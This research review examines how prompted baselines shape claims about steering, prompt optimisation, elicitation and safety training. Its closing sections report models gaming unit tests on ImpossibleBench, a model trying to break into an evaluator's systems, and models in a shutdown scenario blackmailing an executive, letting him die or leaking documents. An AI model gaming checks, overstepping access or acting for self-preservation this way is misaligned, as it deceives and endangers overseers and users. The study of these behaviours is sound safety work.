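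By 2026, some steering methods had passed the prompt on AxBench's own score. One was PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the losses that accompanied this improvement. On Gemma 2 2B, a version of PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but it lowered the instruction rating by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. Because AxBench's score is a harmonic mean of the ratings, the large gain in the concept rating outweighed the loss in the instruction rating.

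Yang and colleagues then added the regression checks that AxBench lacks, including tests of academic knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They combined 11 measures of loss into one average and compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No steering method produced more of the concept than the prompt without causing a larger average loss. The average weights every measure equally, but the methods ranked differently on different measures, so a developer who cared about only one measure might choose a different method.

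They also tested the 2B model on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using steering built from English examples. On AxBench's score, the prompt kept all of the improvement over the plain model that it had shown in English. PSR kept 92%, RePS 57% and DiffMean 46%. The steered models usually still mentioned the concept, but their answers were often less relevant and less fluent than in English.

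### When the user works against the prompt

In all these tests, the user doesn't object to the concept. A prompt may be a weaker competitor when it forbids something the user wants. Wu, Yu and colleagues first tested suppression without any attempt to override the prompt. They rewrote requests to draw out a concept, prompted the model to avoid it, and reversed the concept rating so that leaving the concept out earned 2 points. Prompting scored higher than steering on every model, for example 1.258 to 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B.

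They then took 20 rules about the form of an answer and had users try to override them. The table shows suppression scores, out of 2, with the prompt placed before the user's message.

| Model | Prompt | RePS steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.561 | 0.952 or 0.518, depending on the layer |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The prompt did worse on larger models, whereas it had done better on them when the user was cooperative. Wu, Yu and colleagues explain that a model that follows instructions better is also better at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones. Steering held up better because a user's message cannot remove it, although on the 9B model it beat the prompt at only one of the two layers. Putting the prompt after the user's message lowered its scores further in this test. Under another type of attack on Gemma 3 12B, however, a prompt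 in that position did about as well as steering.

The prompted scores are low here for a different reason than on AxBench's main test. These models can leave a concept out when told to, but the prompt fails because a user can override it. Steering or training can therefore help when a developer needs a behaviour to withstand hostile users, even where a prompt is the best method for everyone else.

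In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between keeping a steered model generally useful and stopping users from suppressing the steered concept. They reduced it by steering only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates its response.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built steering controls into a model from the start of training. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives steering signals through a separate channel that the text of a conversation cannot alter. It withstood counter-steering that overcame both prompts and ordinary steering on open models of similar size. Those models had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. A smaller experiment gives better evidence because the models it compared were trained by matching recipes. A 400-million-parameter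 version with the channel was both easier to steer and harder to subvert than a conventional model of the same size.

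## How much the baseline depends on the prompt

InstructGPT did little searching for a better prompt, and AxBench did none. If more searching would have raised the prompted score by five points, then five points of the gain credited to training could also have come from a better prompt. The size of this error depends on the model, the test and the program that reads the answers.

### Better prompts on standard benchmarks

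HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public framework that runs many models through the same tests, usually with one fixed prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) re-ran seven of its benchmarks on six models. It compared HELM's usual prompt, which gives an instruction and no worked examples, with the same instruction in a fixed template, a version that also asked the model to reason step by step, and prompts from two automatic optimisers, programs that search for a better prompt. The optimisers never had access to the test questions. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

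| Model | HELM's prompt | Step by step | Best of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

HELM's prompt understated performance by about six points on average. The last column slightly overstates the gain, because the winning prompts were chosen by their scores on the test questions. But asking every model to reason step by step, without selecting among prompts, raised scores by 5.7 points, and the optimisers added almost nothing to that. The model that gained least, o3 Mini, already reasons before answering. Newer models that do the same probably lose less from a bare prompt, though they may be sensitive to other omissions from it.

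Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with HELM's prompt and 35.3% with a better one. Fine-tuning that model to reach 35% would have looked like a 14-point gain over HELM's baseline, even though the better prompt achieved about the same score without fine-tuning.

Model rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some changes were small. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, with error margins of about three points on each score. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) compared model rankings before and after prompt optimisation using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was only 0.23 over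 eight datasets and five models. They ran each optimisation once, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

### How an automatic prompt optimiser works

Most optimisers are variations on a simple loop. The version in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) goes as follows:

1. The researchers write a starting prompt and divide their questions into training, validation and test sets.
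2. The program runs the model with the current prompt on the training questions and collects the ones it gets wrong.
3. It gives the prompt and the failures to a language model, which writes several revised prompts.
4. It scores the revised prompts on the validation questions and keeps the best.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, in this case for up to three rounds.
6. The researchers run the final prompt on the test questions.

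MIPROv2, one of the two optimisers in the HELM study, also searches for worked examples to put in the prompt. It takes them from the model's successful answers to training questions. After each trial, it updates an estimate of which combinations of instructions and examples are likely to score well, and uses that estimate to choose what to try next.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested whether step 3 is a kind of learning, in which the program diagnoses an error and corrects it. On a logic task called Web of Lies, writing five revisions at each step and keeping the best worked significantly better than accepting every revision unchecked. Writing one revision and keeping it only if it helped did not work significantly better. On this task, most of the benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt. A description of a prompted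 baseline is therefore incomplete without the number of prompts tried, much as a description of a trained model is incomplete without the number of training steps.

A thorough search for prompts can produce a baseline that training fails to beat. *GEPA* (2025) introduced an optimiser in which a language model reviews the record of each attempt before rewriting the prompt. Across six tasks, GEPA's prompts outperformed a standard RL method by 6% on average, using as few as one thirty-fifth as many attempts.

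Searching for a better prompt can also lower the score. In the HELM study, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%. It compared prompts on only 35 validation questions, so a poor prompt could easily have looked like a good one. Adding instructions doesn't necessarily help either. When Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and 20 if-then rules to an adventure game's system prompt, the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Those models are old now, but a prompt that lists every desired behaviour may still be a weaker baseline than a short one.

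### Correct answers that the grader misses

A grader that fails to recognise correct answers can also make training look more effective than it is. In the 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. Most reported scores for the starting model well below its official scores or those from standardised evaluations. In several cases, the starting model, when evaluated properly, did better than the model after RL. Chandak and his co-authors argue that researchers could have matched such gains without training, by using the right answer format, a better program for reading the answers, the recommended sampling settings and a few worked examples.

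*Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model beat its base model on MATH500, a set of competition problems, when neither had an example to follow. Once the base model had a single example showing the expected format, it beat the fine-tuned model.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain can come from format alone. Lyu took models trained with RL on mathematics and tested them on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Many grading programs look for the answer inside a typeset box. The base models tended to write "The correct answer is B" in plain text, whereas the trained models tended to put the B in a box. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with grading programs copied from public code and then with a program that accepts either form. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain shrank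 from 22.5 points to 4.0 under the second program, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain.

Asking for the box in the prompt hardly helped, and format still explained 79% of the gain. Requesting the right format is not enough if the base model doesn't follow the request and the grader can't read what it writes instead. Format explained only about 2% of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair, whose base model used the box when asked. Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts and did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82% does not estimate the error in published results. It does show how much the grader matters. On one set of outputs, four public grading programs gave results ranging from a gain of 30.6 points to a loss of 1.8.

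### When the best prompt for one model harms the other

*VeriInteresting* is unusual in comparing fine-tuned models with well-prompted base models. It tests 18 models on writing Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and four of them were fine-tuned for it. Each model was tested under ten prompt conditions on two benchmarks, with 20 attempts per task. The main comparison was between each fine-tuned model with the benchmark's own prompt and its base model with the best of the ten prompt conditions.

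The results for VeriReason 7B show how much the baseline depends on the prompt. VeriReason 7B is a Qwen2.5 Coder model trained further using feedback from circuit simulations. The table gives the estimated percentage of tasks in the VeriThoughts benchmark for which at least one of ten attempts would be correct.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | VeriReason 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 82.0 | 86.7 | +4.7 |
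| Rewrite the specification, then code | 89.6 | 48.4 | −41.2 |
| Structured output with reasoning | 88.5 | 92.9 | +4.4 |
| Best for each model | 89.6 | 92.9 | +3.3 |

Under the benchmark's own plain prompt, fine-tuning seems to have added almost five points. But the base model with its best prompt scored 89.6, which is 2.9 points above the fine-tuned model with the plain prompt. When both models received the base model's best prompt, fine-tuning appears to have lowered the score sharply. With each model's own best prompt, fine-tuning added 3.3 points, and on single attempts the gain was smaller, from 65.4% to 66.6%.

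The VeriThoughts models, a separate pair trained on data built for the benchmark of the same name, were the most brittle when the prompt changed. With the plain prompt, the 7B version scored higher than either untuned 7B model did with any prompt. But its single-attempt score fell from 76.4% to 43.3% when the prompt asked for structured output, and to 23.8% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. *VeriInteresting* attributes this to training on a rigid format, which seems to have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions.

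A prompt developed on one of the two models may therefore put the other at a disadvantage in the four-way comparison. To compare what the models can do, researchers should search for a separate prompt for each, using the same number of tries. They should still report the scores under shared prompts, because a 41-point drop under a reasonable instruction is itself a regression that customers who write their own prompts would notice.

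A prompt search can also help to interpret a low score. *VeriInteresting* ran GEPA on two untuned models and found no clear gain over the best hand-designed condition, even with a larger search. It concludes that the models lacked knowledge of hardware that no wording could supply. That is reasonable, but a search with a single optimiser can't rule out a better prompt. In the same study, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 92.5% to 51.4% when it was asked to rewrite the specification first, because it added test code that broke the grader. With that code removed, its score was in line with the other conditions.

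### Rephrasing questions about honesty and flattery

Most of this evidence concerns tests of ability. It is less clear whether wording matters as much on alignment evaluations, and a small experiment from 2026 did not settle the question. In a five-day project, a group new to the field tested 14 models on an honesty evaluation, an evaluation of whether a model will try to persuade people, and their own evaluation of sycophancy, or how readily a model flatters or gives in to the user. They started with two questions for each of the first two evaluations and three for the third. They ran each original question 20 times to see how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same, then ran 26 rewordings, ranging from typos to changes of tone and framing, four times each.

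The group found no clear sign that stronger models were less sensitive to wording, or that deeper changes mattered more than typos, though they had expected both. One rewording, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy, particularly in weaker models. With so many combinations of rewording and evaluation, one such result could be chance, and the group warned against making too much of it.

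The experiment is poor evidence that wording doesn't matter, because its design could have hidden real effects. Many scores on the original questions were already close to 0 or 1. If a model answers honestly in all 20 runs, no rewording can raise its score (a ceiling effect), and a score of 0 likewise can't fall (a floor effect). Four runs are too few to measure scores in the middle of the range precisely. If a model lies half the time, a score from four yes-or-no answers has a standard error of 25 percentage points. On sycophancy, almost every model's score changed more under rewording than under repetition, though this was less clear on the other two evaluations.

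*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used ability tests to compare equivalent wordings of a question with repeated runs of one wording. In 11 of 12 settings, whether the model answered correctly varied more between wordings than between runs. Repeating a single prompt many times therefore gives a precise score for that prompt, but understates the uncertainty about what a prompted model can do.

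### How choosing the lowest score creates a false gain

Even with a good prompt, a test may score low by chance. To see how large a false gain this can create, suppose a researcher has ten tests, and the model's true prompted score on each is 50%. Every test has 100 questions, so a measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The researcher chooses the test with the lowest measured score. With ten normally distributed measurements, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value:

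50 − 1.54 × 5 ≈ 42.3

Now the researcher trains the model with a method that has no effect and tests it again on fresh questions. The expected score is 50%, so the model appears to have gained about eight points. If the researcher reuses the same 100 questions, the false gain is smaller, because only the part of the error that varies from run to run goes away.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect on leaderboards, where models of equal ability have inflated scores near the top and deflated scores near the bottom. The error grows with the number of tests to choose from. With 100 tests, the lowest score would average about 37.5%. Larger tests of 400 questions each would halve both the standard error and the false gain. Choosing the three lowest of the ten tests also helps a little, since their scores would average about 44.7%.

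In practice, some tests really are harder than others, so part of a low score is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for picking the best of several candidates, which applies equally to picking the lowest score:

average error = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ depends on the number of candidates (1.54 for ten), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. The example above had no real differences, so h² is 0 and the whole 7.7 points is error. If the true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 7.1 and h² is 0.5. The lowest score is then on average 10.9 points below the mean of the tests. Half of that gap is real, and the other half, about 5.4 points, will look like improvement at the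 next measurement.

Measuring the baseline again on fresh questions removes this error. In the first example, the new baseline would average 50%, and the useless training would show no gain on average.

Prompt searches produce the opposite error. The winning prompt wins partly by luck, so its score on the questions used to select it is too high, and training will look less effective than it is. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the data used for tuning but 5.2 on test data. In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), the winning prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on validation questions (59.9 to 54.0) but by only 0.1 on test questions. Scoring the chosen prompt on questions not used to select it avoids this error too.

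### What to report with a prompted baseline

Readers can judge a prompted baseline only if they know how hard the researchers tried to improve it. Aali and colleagues want public leaderboards to report scores under several prompts, and suggest disclosing the search budget to discourage gaming. *SPLICE* lists details that researchers easily leave out, including the starting prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the rules for extracting answers, the data split and the number of candidate prompts. Lyu would add the share of the base model's outputs in which the grader finds any answer, which researchers can check before training.

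Researchers should repeat the prompt search as well as the evaluation of the final prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) ran its whole optimisation three times. The gain on held-out questions was positive each time but ranged from 0.079 to 0.130, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either figure.

An adequate report might read like this invented example: "We tried 40 prompts on each model, using 200 questions that appear in no other result. We repeated the search three times and ran each winning prompt five times on 500 new questions. The prompted baseline was 61%, and the three searches gave 59%, 61% and 63%." The full prompts would go in an appendix.

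The report should also state how much it cost to find the prompt and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the prompt adds to each question. In the HELM study, the most expensive optimisation cost less than $10, so a limited budget rarely justifies a careless baseline. But MIPROv2's prompts added an average of 1,816 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt, which scored about as well.

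## Eliciting truthful answers: benchmarks that were too easy

A test can have a good prompt, a reliable grader and a low prompted score, and still be easier than the problem it is meant to represent. This happened in research on getting models to report what they know. In 2025, a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM) did far better than a carefully prompted model on three tests. In January 2026, a mostly new team came close to ICM's results with much simpler prompts. The next month, many of the same researchers released harder tests, on which no method did reliably well.

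### Questions that people cannot mark

Developers usually train models on human judgements of which answers are good. If people cannot tell which answers are right, the model may learn to repeat their mistakes or to write whatever convinces them. Elicitation research tries to get the model to report what it learned in its original training.

Easy-to-hard training uses only questions whose answers people can grade, in the hope that the model will answer harder ones truthfully too. Unsupervised elicitation uses the hard questions themselves, without any grades. It relies on signs of truth that a program can check without knowing the right answers, such as consistency, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right.

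The evidence for easy-to-hard training is mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and when the gap was large, the trained model sometimes scored below the original model prompted without examples. But these levels measure difficulty for models, which was only weakly related to most measures of difficulty for people, so the result is only indirect evidence about questions that people find hard to mark.

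ICM is an unsupervised method, introduced by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It takes a collection of unmarked claims and searches for the set of true and false labels that fits together best, using this score:

score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

P is the probability the model gives to a label after reading the other labelled claims as examples, and α sets the weight of the first term. If three labels follow a pattern the model recognises, and it gives each a probability of 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is about −0.3. If there is no pattern and each label has a probability of 0.5, the sum is about −2.1. Labelling every claim true would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions.

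The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates as more likely, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it recover from poor early guesses. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

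They tested ICM on three tasks: judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). Their prompted baseline used a prompt from Askell et al. (2021) and often did no better than guessing. Training on ICM's labels matched training on the correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and beat training on crowdworkers' labels for Alpaca. By the rule of thumb about low prompted scores, these tests looked like excellent targets.

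Wen and colleagues also showed where ICM must fail. They made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model could not know about the preference. They also used ICM's labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained on human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and coding and higher on chat and safety.

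*Coherence Maximization* also had uneven results in a later study of predicting the views of different groups. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports that examples labelled by ICM did as well as correctly labelled ones on all four of its datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, a survey of opinions in different countries, the ICM-labelled examples scored 71.7% and the correctly labelled ones 71.2%. But compared with a prompt without examples, ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and lowered the score for Brazil.

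### Simple prompts against an elaborate method

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM mattered. The simplest put a few example questions in the prompt and labelled half of them true and half false at random. Another, bootstrapping, had the model label some questions without examples, then used those as examples for labelling more questions, and repeated the process. Another step enforced consistency by accepting the solution the model scored highest for each mathematics problem, if that score was above zero, and rejecting any that contradicted it.

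The table shows how much of the available improvement these methods achieved across the main datasets. A value of 0% means no improvement over the original model without examples, and 100% means matching the correct labels.

| Source of labels | Used as examples in a prompt | Used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels can help because the examples still show the model what the task is and how to answer. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about ten points to 61%, while correctly labelled examples raised it to about 68%. The prompted score was therefore low in large part because the prompt had no examples, and the model did not need to be taught what a correct solution was.

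Even a space at the end of the prompt may have lowered the baseline. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so after a stray space they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved scores slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled ones. On another test, which involved guessing the gender of a blog's author, Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the prompted model and 80% with correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, a gap of three points instead of 15. They suspect that differences in the prompt format explain part of this change.

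The comparison with correct labels also favored the unsupervised methods, because it used only about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another ten points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some dropped to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size.

Some of the high scores on TruthfulQA may also come from leaked labels. Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice used the correct labels to decide which answers had to share a label. One question asks for the largest European city that is not a national capital in the sense of hosting the government, and its listed wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the program is told that all of these must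 have the same label, it only needs to identify one obviously wrong answer to label the others correctly.

The comparison with ICM is less certain because Shrivastava and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper. When they ran the public code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, even though the original researchers had confirmed the settings. They concluded that matching a few thousand correct labels on datasets like these "is not a very high bar".

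### Three conveniences and how to remove them

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues identified three properties that made earlier datasets too easy. No feature of the data stood out to the model more than truth did, the training sets had similar numbers of true and false claims, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

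| Convenience removed | Datasets |
|---|---|
| No feature more salient than truth | GSM8K with a professor endorsing one of two solutions at random, or with altered punctuation or tense; political statements labelled for both accuracy and leaning; news comments labelled for both toxicity and sexual explicitness |
| Balanced training set | GSM8K with anything from 0% to 100% correct solutions; computer command sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% are safe |
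| Only questions with a definite answer | GSM8K solutions mixed with political value judgements |

The prompted baselines were a prompt without examples and one with randomly labelled examples. Canavan and colleagues compared these with bootstrapping and with several probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. One unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the activations for a claim followed by "yes" and for the same claim followed by "no", and learns to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. The researchers also combined the two approaches and pooled many probes. To estimate an upper limit, they gave some prompts and probes the correct labels.

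**Salient features.** When a professor endorsed one of the two solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy on GSM8K. Changing the punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. The professor was right only half the time, but a model without labels could not learn that, and an expert's opinion is normally some evidence. Part of the drop may therefore reflect reasonable trust in the professor.

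The political statements do not have that problem. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's labels still matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only some pools of probes avoided this error, and they made the corresponding one on news comments, where most methods tracked toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

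CCS subtracts the average "yes" activation from the "yes" examples and the average "no" activation from the "no" examples, to remove the effect of the word. If the training set is unbalanced so that every claim is correct, "yes" always makes a true statement and "no" a false one, so the subtraction should also remove information about truth. CCS did get worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. But when they were all wrong, it did at least as well as on balanced data, which this argument does not predict.

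On the command sequences, Canavan and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those sequences, scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B model.

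**Questions without a definite answer.** A good method should give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and political value judgements scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of scores for mathematics, P the set for politics, Var the variance and μ the mean. If the two means are equal, relative confidence is about 94% when the standard deviations are 4 for mathematics and 1 for politics, and 50% when both are 4. Some methods scored above 0.8 AUROC on mathematics, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. In a later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers explain that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

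### Why this tells more than a low score

When researchers remove one convenience from a test and leave the rest unchanged, they can compare scores before and after and identify a likely cause for any drop, which they couldn't do from a low score alone. The versions with altered tense and punctuation show that the extra text alone did little harm. Where a probe with correct labels does well, as on the mixture of mathematics and politics, the model's activations must contain the needed information.

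The command sequences isolate the effect of imbalance less well than some of the other new tests, because scores on them were already low with balanced training data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as length, so low scores on this test can't be explained by imbalance alone.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used the same approach on probes meant to detect false answers. They had models play characters such as flat-earthers. At first, every false answer followed a character's system prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, two probes had looked equally good in the original test, with an AUROC of 0.901 for one based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?"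 and 0.899 for one trained on simple factual statements. In the new test, the first fell to 0.328, which means it tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones, while the second fell only to 0.885.

The researchers then tested three possible explanations, including that probes confuse telling the truth with following instructions. Their new probe passed all three tests, but they had designed its training data with these problems in mind. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests but still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so something else must have caused the failure. A method can therefore pass tests for every known shortcut and still depend on an unknown one.

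### Whether the harder tests resemble real use

One objection is that a researcher can make any method fail with a strange enough test. Canavan and colleagues accept this for their mixture of mathematics and politics questions, which were so different that some methods just learned to tell the two kinds apart. They answer that most of their datasets are more realistic than earlier stress tests, and that flattery, political bias and confusion over toxicity are known problems in language models. They also warn that a method could pass their tests and still fail in real use.

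Their results have limits too. They did not test fine-tuning. They also replaced ICM with bootstrapping, a substitute that needs less compute, so they did not show that ICM itself fails on the new datasets. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

One way to meet the objection is to test models that already have the problem. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, point out that models trained to lie for an experiment may not resemble models that mislead people in practice, so they tested Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political topics. But researchers still need to know the right answers to score such a test. Nobody knows the answers to the questions that motivate this research, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore fail without anyone noticing.

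Developers may also fix only the problems that a published stress test contains. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post raised this worry, suggesting that someone might add training data until the latest benchmark was 90% solved. The reply was that such a result would be encouraging if it held across several realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, and did not exploit differences between the benchmarks and real use. Those new tests would serve as held-out evaluations.

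## Cheating and blackmail tests: the effect of telling the model not to

Some evaluations count how often a model does something nobody wants, such as faking a solution to a programming task or blackmailing a colleague. The obvious prompted baseline is an instruction not to do it. If the model often misbehaves despite the instruction, training has room to lower the rate. On two tests from 2025, such an instruction nearly eliminated the behavior in some cases and had no effect in others, depending on the model and the task.

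### Coding tasks that an honest program cannot pass

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run it and compare its results with the expected ones. A model that can't pass the tests honestly may tamper with them or write code that recognises them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. In one task, the instructions imply that the answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An honest solution fails, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate.

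The researchers altered 103 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 real software repair tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected value in the tests. In the other, they kept the original test and added a second that required a different result. Some models edited the tests. Others created objects that counted as equal to anything, or wrote functions that tracked how often they had been called so they could return a different result the second time.

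Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on LiveCodeBench, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if a test contradicted the specification, explain the flaw, and not adapt the code to pass it. The table gives cheating rates on the version of the benchmark with two conflicting tests.

| Tasks and model | Looser prompt | Strictest prompt |
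|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

The loosest prompt is slightly unfair because it includes a request to pass all the tests, which an honest programmer can't do. A second prompt left out that request, but both OpenAI models still cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The improvement came from instructions on what to do about a faulty test.

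For GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, training could improve on the strictest prompt by at most one percentage point. Training could still be worth doing, because few people who ask for code add a paragraph about contradictory tests, and with something like the loosest prompt, the model cheats 92% of the time. If training cut that to 5% with no special wording, cheating would fall by 87 points for those users, even though the trained model would cheat slightly more than the original does with the strictest prompt.

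Much of GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on SWE-bench came from the set-up, so it is a less promising target for training than it looks. The strictest prompt told the model to stop, but the program running the test kept reporting failures and asking for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models a phrase that would end the task and call for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. A search for a better prompted baseline should therefore vary the model's options as well as the prompt's wording.

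The researchers also checked for losses on the original, solvable tasks. The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on these tasks, but with about 100 problems, a loss of several points could go undetected. Hiding the tests from the model reduced cheating to nearly zero but lowered its score on these tasks. Giving the model read-only access to the tests restored that score, but the model could still cheat in other ways.

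These results are for models from 2025, so they can't show whether current models have saturated ImpossibleBench (scored so well that it no longer separates them). Models do still cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a different set of tasks with tempting shortcuts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

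### Blackmail, with and without an instruction

In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

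In 2026, an independent project extended the test to 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. One condition added an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. The table shows blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | No added instruction | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
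| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

By the rule of thumb about low prompted scores, blackmail is a poor target for training GPT-4.1 and a good one for DeepSeek Chat. But the instruction never mentions blackmail, and a model might not see exposing an affair as a threat to safety. In another scenario, the executive is trapped in an overheating server room and the model can cancel the call for help. The same instruction cut the rate at which DeepSeek V4 Pro let him die from 91% to between 10% and 13%. But it also cut that model's leaking of confidential documents from 54% to 12%, and leaking is no more obviously a safety matter than blackmail. The vague wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a direct ban on blackmail would make a stronger baseline.

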